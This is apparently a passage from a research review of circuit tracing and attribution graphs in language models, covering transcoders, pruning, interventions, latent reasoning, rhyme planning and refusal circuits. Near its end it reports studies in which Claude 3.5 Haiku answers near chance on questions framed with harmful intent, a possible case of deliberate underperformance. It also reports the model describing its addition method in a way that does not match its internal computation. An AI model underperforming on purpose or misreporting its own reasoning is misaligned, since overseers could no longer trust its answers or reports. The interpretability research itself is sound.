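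To find all the edges into one target, the software runs a single backward pass with the nonlinear parts frozen, so the compute needed for the graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, because everything between two features in it is linear, but they may be wrong for the original model. Attribution patching also uses a backward pass, but can only estimate effects with it.

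The part of each weight that runs straight through the residual stream at one position is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these fixed weights hard to use as a single map of circuits for all prompts, because many of the largest ones connect features with no evident relation, including pairs that were never active together in their data. The weights made more sense when they looked only at features active on two-digit addition. Researchers therefore mostly study one prompt at a time. In a joint review with other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

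### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and rescale the weights of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They then score each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output.

Suppose the output "DAG" has three incoming edges: 6 from a "say DAG" feature, 3 from a "say DA" feature and −1 from something else. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "say DAG" in turn gets half its input from "say DA", then "say DA" has an influence of 0.3 directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 indirectly, or 0.6 in total. For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix *A*, the same sum over routes of every length is

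*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

By default, pruning keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80 per cent of the total influence, and then enough of the most influential edges to account for 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. Because influence scores are unsigned, a node that strongly suppresses the answer can also be kept.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and cuts the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent, as measured by the completeness score. This score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence. Anything pruned counts as error. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose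 the default thresholds by hand to balance size against detail.

A graph can also be small because the transcoder had few active features to begin with. Lindsey and colleagues tested how much to limit active features in training and how much to prune afterward, and they advise against relying on either alone. They suggest training the transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

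### Reading the graph for an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to put the three letters together within one forward pass.

To read the graph, a researcher first has to label its features, mostly by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. Features in early layers often respond to one word, and features in late layers often promote one, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researcher may also have to look at what they connect to. Researchers often mislabel features. On addition problems, where Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on every possible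 input, they found that a feature they had labeled as responding to any sum ending in 5 actually responded to "6 plus 9".

Researchers next group features that play the same role into supernodes. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They can form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Grouping is often unavoidable because learned features tend to be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a "say 'during'" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku using twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so they do it by hand and acknowledge that it is somewhat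 subjective.

With the supernodes in place, the graph has three main paths to "DAG":

- "Digital" feeds features that promote a "D" in first place.
- "Analytics" feeds features that promote an "A" in second place. Together with "Digital", it also feeds a "say DA" group.
- "Group" feeds features that promote a "G" in third place.

These letter features raise both a "say DAG" feature and the output. Each of the three words also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention carries there without going through any later MLP layer. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has begun with "N". They help explain why the model produces an acronym and doesn't repeat the "N".

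The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although the model must somehow match it to the "N" already written. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the graph doesn't show that effect. A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that a word was unimportant.

### Testing the graph in the original model

The account of "DAG" so far comes entirely from the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They altered what a supernode's features write to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, let the later layers compute as usual with attention frozen, and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output.

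The researchers first set each supernode's features to the negative of their original activations. Doing this to a word's features reduced the activity of the matching letter features, as expected from the graph. Activity in the "say DA" group fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", which is consistent with the graph's paths from both words to that group. But suppressing the "A" group had only a minor effect on the output. That group contains one feature, compared with six in the "D" group, and the researchers saw an effect when they changed the strength from −1 to −5. They describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc.

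Some of this agreement is automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A raises B, B raises C, and C raises a token. Suppressing A will almost always lower B, because the edge and the experiment rely on the same fixed weights. Only the effects on C and the token really test the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank all the feature pairs in the same order. So the graph is a good guide to which effects are large, although it gets a fair number wrong.

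Researchers can also insert features from another prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2 2B, an open model with 2 billion weights. They found Texas features in the Dallas graph and California features in the Oakland graph. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent. As with steering, researchers can learn little from changes this large about how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

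### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

Models often repeat and strengthen a feature across many layers. When each layer has its own transcoder, every repetition becomes a separate node. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues show that the graph from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. A CLT can cover all of these with features in layer 1, because those features can write directly to every later layer. On a similar example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

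Shorter paths also leave fewer points where errors can enter. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In another of their examples, it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, although the completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78).

The shortcut can hide something the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the CLT graph doesn't. If the original model works that way too, the CLT graph is tidier but less faithful than the per-layer graph.

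CLTs also need far more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The ratio is roughly half the model's number of layers, so a CLT for a 36-layer model would need about 18 times as many. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a common AI processor, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844. They report that CLTs still match or outperform per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute. In tests on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, Lindsey and colleagues also found an advantage at equal size, though not a dramatic one.

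It isn't clear which score a better transcoder should improve. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between how well a transcoder copies each layer and how well the whole replacement model behaves like the original, and shows that the two can diverge. Lindsey and colleagues saw this when they trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's final output. The gap between the replacement model's predictions and the original's shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

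### Open tools and replications

Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders cannot redo the original experiments, but they can apply the method to open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced circuit-tracer, a library that computes graphs, prunes them and runs interventions. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote it. The library also works through Neuronpedia, a website where users can make and label graphs without writing code. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review.

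The library does not train transcoders, so their availability limits which models people can study with it. Hanna and colleagues supplied per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, but supplied CLTs only for models with 1 and 2 billion. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which describes a later version, also lists a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion weights. Neuronpedia (2026) has since added graphs that include attention, from another group, OpenMOSS.

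In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that covers the whole process, from training a CLT to building the graph. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Much of the difficulty is storage, because the activations for that run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced them to about 4.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the method's results with a circuit that was already known. It used a CLT with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small, and the replacement model reached 59 per cent next-token accuracy. The researchers drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that make later years more likely and earlier ones less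 likely.

The graph led to features that do much the same, without the laborious experiments behind the original finding. But one feature affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a table than a general comparison. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire could not say whether these features reflect how GPT-2 works or how a CLT divides up the computation. Selecting the features with one prompt may also have included some that matter little to the task in general.

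### Proposing a mechanism and testing it

Patching an attention head's output measures its total effect in the original model, including any change it causes in later attention patterns. The edges of an attribution graph represent direct effects in a substitute model, so a mechanism inferred from the graph is a hypothesis that can only be tested by intervening in the original model.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) drew attribution graphs for sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". The graphs contained features for "accountant", a word the model had not yet written, with edges leading towards "an". This suggested that the model had chosen the noun before the article. To test this, they set such features to zero in the model, and "an" became less likely.

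An intervention may fail to have the predicted effect because the graph is wrong, because the change was too weak, or because previously inactive features became active and made up for the loss, as the backup heads do in the circuit for choosing between two names.

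## What steps does a model take without writing them down?

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to look for Texas as an unwritten step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question. They then tested for that step by changing features in the model itself. They used the same approach to check whether the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

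The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" includes features for words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital", and features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. Other features promote particular outputs, such as a "say a capital" group that raises the logits of capital cities and a "say Austin" group that raises Austin's.

The Dallas features activate the Texas features, which activate "say Austin". The "capital" features activate "say a capital", which also activates "say Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

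If this account is right, researchers should be able to change which state the model picks without stopping it from naming a capital. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group in turn by giving its features negative activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

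Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from the graph for the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for other places also worked, but they had to be injected more strongly when the place was not a US state. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

The swap shows that the model can get from a state to its capital internally, but not how much the original answer depended on the Texas step, because a strong injection could override a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also chose to present cases where their method had worked. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that the mechanism operates on these prompts but may not operate on others.

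### The same step in other models

Small open models make it easier to study how often the intermediate step appears. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made graphs of Gemma-2 2B for 100 questions like the Dallas one. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. They had GPT-5 mini, another language model, group the features, and it found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs. The researchers found such features by hand in two of the other three.

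GPT-5 mini also saw the prompts, which may have biased its groupings towards the expected step. But interventions support the labels. Switching the group off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activations raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong. These changes are much smaller than the tenfold boost in the earlier Gemma experiment, so they are better evidence that the step contributes at its normal strength.

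*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a wider set of swaps in a Gemma 2 model, covering all the US states. The model named the intended capital for 72.8 per cent of pairs. But a swap could involve features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of them, and changing the capital's own features is not evidence that the model takes an intermediate step.

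Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the step without a transcoder. They used a lens, a method that translates the residual stream at one layer and position into the words it would tend to produce. In Gemma-3 4B, which has 34 layers, they could read the state or country at the city's name from as early as layer 7. On the Dallas prompt, they swapped the state by removing the part of the residual stream that pointed towards "Texas" and adding a multiple of the direction for "California". The model had given "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent, and after the swap it gave "Sacramento" 89 per cent. Across their two-step questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, such swaps could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

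Zahedi and colleagues edited the state at the last token of the prompt and found that the model did not use "Texas" there, even though "Texas" was also readable at that position a few layers before "Austin" appeared. Someone reading the layers in order would therefore mistake this "Texas" for the intermediate step.

A model can also take an unwritten step when it starts from a picture. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers showed national flags to a model that handles images and text and asked it about the countries' capitals. Across 40 cases, changing only the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, but changing the capital's representation as well worked more often.

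### Questions without a shortcut

Countries and states may be unusually easy intermediate steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models could combine the two facts needed for an answer in 80 per cent of cases when the unstated step was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year. An example with a year asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actor was born.

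*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death without writing any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Haiku did very poorly even on two-step questions, so its circuit for Dallas is not evidence that it can chain facts in general.

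Gemini scored lower, at 46 and 18 per cent, when Greenblatt left out a string of numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. Models have continued to improve at this. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra does much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These scores don't show whether the newer models take the same kind of steps as Gemma does for Dallas.

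A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts and some two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only by itself.

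In both cases, the lower layers formed the intermediate entity correctly, and the difference was in the upper layers. When a fact appears by itself, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, and they had not learned to do it for facts seen only by themselves. A Texas feature is therefore useful only if later layers have learned to use it. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and ran the whole stack twice, the model could answer every type of question.

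Longer chains may not follow a fixed order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that take two to four steps. They copied activations into a separate prompt that makes the model put their content into words, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity was readable. On two-step questions, the intermediate entity came before the answer, as the Dallas account predicts. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6.

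Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The order in which entities become readable does not by itself show the order in which the model uses them. But the researchers also corrupted activations one at a time, and the results suggest that early recall of the answer affects the output, especially in weaker models and on longer chains. Such recall would be something like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

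### Separate parts for recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that a model has separate parts for recall and for reasoning. This isn't obvious, because the Dallas question itself requires a model to recall two facts. Their abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments they describe use one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion weights and 28 layers.

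They used 60 prompts. Half asked for facts, such as the capital of France, and half called for reasoning, for example by working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They identified layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two sets, then disabled them:

| Disabled parts | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
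| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Control | −2% | −2% |

With 30 prompts in each set, a 15 per cent drop is at most four or five answers. The sets also contain different kinds of text, such as a puzzle in Chickasaw and a question about France, so some of these parts may respond to the kind of text rather than the need to reason. Fartale and colleagues conclude that deeper layers do the reasoning, yet the layers they list as consistently specialised for it are 1, 2 and 18, and their list for recall includes layers 17, 19 and 25. Their results show that damaging some parts lowers accuracy on one set of prompts more than the other, which is far from enough to establish a general reasoning circuit.

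### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model could write the second line of a couplet by improvising until the last word and then finding a rhyme, or by choosing the last word first and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

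The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun. There, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted "rabbit".

The researchers tested whether position mattered by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only when made at the line break. The "rabbit" features also shaped the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

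Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit," which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

So the model can use an early representation of a line's last word to shape the whole line. The injections can't show how often it does this without intervention, because they supply the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

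### Planning in smaller and larger models

A probe can predict a future word from a model's activations even when the model hasn't planned it. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the next few numbers, but the model has no need to plan them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. A representation of a word or concept must cause the model to produce it later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, the model may already represent Austin at "Texas". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next anyway.

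A graph alone does not meet this standard. Patel and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma-2 2B completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features about rivers were active, although the sentence had not mentioned water, and the model could go on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like planning, but they report no intervention to test it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun, between "is" and "are" before a number, or between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun. In the first task, all five chose "a" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The two smallest never chose "an", while the largest chose it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

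When a model had wrongly chosen "a", setting the features for the planned noun to five times their usual activation made "an" much more likely. The same change had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", so the features seem to matter mainly when the model has to use the less common article. The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers froze the other features, which suggests that a feature for "accountant" works partly through later features that promote "an". The experiments also succeeded with "is" and "are" but went less well with Spanish articles.

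These tasks require planning only a word or so ahead, and the same models planned much less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for its ordinary rhymes, which is evidence of planning.

To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, then had the steered model complete them. If the model had planned the steered lines around the new rhyme, they should have been easier to complete with it, but the success rate was similar for both sets. The graphs suggest this is because the model begins the second line with little planning, and attention heads pick up the rhyme from the first line only near the end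 of the second.

Hanna and Ameisen's study supports the idea that models prepare for a later word, but it limits how far the poem result applies. They found no strong evidence that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights write a whole line to lead up to its rhyme.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did find backward planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme and added the difference between the averages at a single token. To test whether the earlier words of the second line led towards its rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the last word again. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer contained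 a line to rhyme with. In the same test, lines written under steering led to the target rhyme at similar rates.

The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose the last word, which could hide a slight preference in the words before it. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed some, so their steering may have been incomplete.

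The position of the plan also varies between models. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all the models by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Activation patching in Gemma2 9B helps explain how information about the rhyme reaches the second line. Giving two attention heads their activations from a steered run, while leaving the model otherwise unsteered, recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break.

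Maar and colleagues were less successful at steering models towards a particular word. When they tried to make a line end in "night" or "light", which rhyme, the probability changed by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that even small models prepare for a sound, but that planning for a specific word, such as "rabbit", may emerge only in larger ones.

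## How do unrelated influences combine in a single answer?

In the Dallas example, each step depends on the one before. But an answer can also depend on influences that have little to do with each other, such as the facts of a question and the user's tone. Attribution graphs and activation patching can both separate such influences. A graph divides the model's computation on one prompt into the contributions of each influence, while patching changes one influence and measures the effect.

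### Adding up paths and testing combinations

A source in an attribution graph can affect the output through several paths. A path's contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weights along that path, and the source's total contribution is the sum over its paths. If a feature raises a logit by 2.0 directly and by 1.5 through a second feature, but lowers it by 0.5 through a third, its total contribution is 3.0.

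This total doesn't show what would happen without the source, because features have thresholds. In the earlier acronym example, removing "Analytics" lowers the activation of the "DA" feature by 1.2, which matches its edge, but removing "Digital" lowers the activation by the full 2.7, switching the feature off. Removing both also lowers it by 2.7, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects (3.9).

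With patching, a researcher can test this by changing factor A alone, factor B alone and then both:

interaction = joint effect − (effect of A + effect of B)

Suppose A and B each raise the logit difference by 1.0 alone, but together they raise it by 3.5. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, or 3.5 − (1.0 + 1.0) = 1.5. If either factor alone could produce the full effect, then A, B and the two together might each raise the logit difference by 1.0, and the interaction would be −1.0. An interaction of zero means the effects add.

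The interaction's sign also depends on whether the experiment adds or removes the factors. In the "DA" example, removing the two words gives an interaction of 2.7 − 3.9 = −1.2. If the prompt starts with neither word, adding "Digital" gives an activation of 1.5, adding "Analytics" gives 0 and adding both gives 2.7, so the interaction is 2.7 − (1.5 + 0) = +1.2.

### Why credit has no unique division

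In the example with a joint effect of 3.5, A gets credit for 1.0 if it is counted first and 2.5 if it is counted second. The same is true of B, and nothing in the model makes either order the right one. Measuring what each factor adds when the other is present gives 2.5 twice, or 5.0 in total, which is more than the joint effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives each factor 1.75. This is a reasonable convention, but it hides that 1.5 of the 3.5 appears only when both factors are present.

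With three factors, the convention can determine whether a pair seems to interact at all. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) consider three random inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third. Some standard measures give every pair an interaction of zero, while others give plus or minus a quarter. Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with separate numbers for what an input contributes uniquely, redundantly and only in combination with others.

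Interactions can be large in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) re-examined the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between two names, treating one head as the first factor and the rest of the model as the second. Restoring one name mover head in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered it by only 0.29. The head therefore ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

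Groups of heads also interact. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing, so no fixed share of the credit could describe their effect in both cases.

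Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model disappears if later layers respond linearly to both. The interaction also tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. On a task where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). On the two-name task in GPT-2 medium, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

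The effects of single patches are also a poor guide to the effects of joint ones. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) fitted a formula with interaction terms to single patches of the two-name circuit, and the formula predicted the effects of joint patches far less accurately than guessing the average. Researchers therefore have to measure the combinations, and even ten factors have 1,024 combinations.

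### Two paths to one sum

According to Lindsey and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the numbers along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

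The two paths can single out one answer even if their effects on the logits simply add. Suppose the rough path adds 4 to the logit of every number from 88 to 96, the last-digit path adds 4 to every number ending in 5, and all numbers from 0 to 99 are otherwise equally likely. The logit of 95 then rises by 4 with either path and by 8 with both, so the interaction is zero. But the probability of 95 is 1 per cent with neither path, about 9 per cent with either one and 75 per cent with both, so the paths appear to interact strongly when measured by probability. Whether two influences interact can therefore depend on the scale, which is one more reason to measure logits.

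The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic citations, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the original feature changed the prediction through the features for sums. Its direct effect on the output was weak, so counting only the direct edge would underestimate the feature's influence.

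When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The evidence covers one sum and depends on the graph being right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether further training could make such reports match what happens inside the model.

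Earlier patching experiments had suggested that models add up many small clues. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. The model reaches 158 because many such neurons each raise that answer's logit a little.

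Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. Other rules presumably kept accuracy from falling further. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's logit, so their total contribution mattered more than their number.

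*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions, which fits the last-digit path in Claude. It also cites work that describes numbers inside models as points on a helix. These accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that follows a simple rule could also be part of a digit circuit.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Some influences determine whether the model answers at all. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model's response was an apology that it could find no record of such a person. In the attribution graph, features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that respond to almost any user request activate the "can't answer" features, so the model seems to decline by default.

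For Michael Jordan, a group of features for familiar people and known answers inhibits the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, and in one case chess. Suppressing those features on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical".

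Unexpectedly, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the original activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Even so, the partial account helps explain one kind of invented fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing those weakly active features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model can usually supply the requested fact when a name is familiar, but here it had no correct paper to give.

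A role that the user assigns can also make the model decline to answer. In the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know, but it answered correctly when told it was a graduate student. A feature for difficult problems was active in both cases. That feature was inactive when the model, still in the preschool role, was asked for the square root of 25, and it answered. Boosting the feature on this easier question made the model more likely to refuse. The example comes from a single graph, but it has the pattern of a positive interaction, since neither the role nor the difficulty was enough to cause a refusal without the other.

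### Rival diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When limited to one more symptom for a doctor to ask about, the model suggested visual disturbances. These are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

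The graph included features for preeclampsia, which received their strongest input from pregnancy, then blood pressure, and less from the other symptoms. It also included features for disorders of the bile system, an alternative diagnosis. The preeclampsia features promoted further signs of the disease, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of bile system disorders.

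So both diagnoses were available, and the answer depended on which was stronger. But the experiment changed the diagnosis rather than the symptoms, so it doesn't show whether the effects of pregnancy and high blood pressure simply add or reinforce each other. It was also a textbook case. For a man whose symptoms suggested heart trouble, the graph contained two plausible diagnoses, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared them when it chose to ask about chest pain.

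### A question asked with harmful intent

The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, describes a stranger combination. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

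That is about what guessing would achieve. If the model had consistently picked the wrong answer in order to withhold the right one, accuracy should have been close to zero. The researchers considered three explanations:

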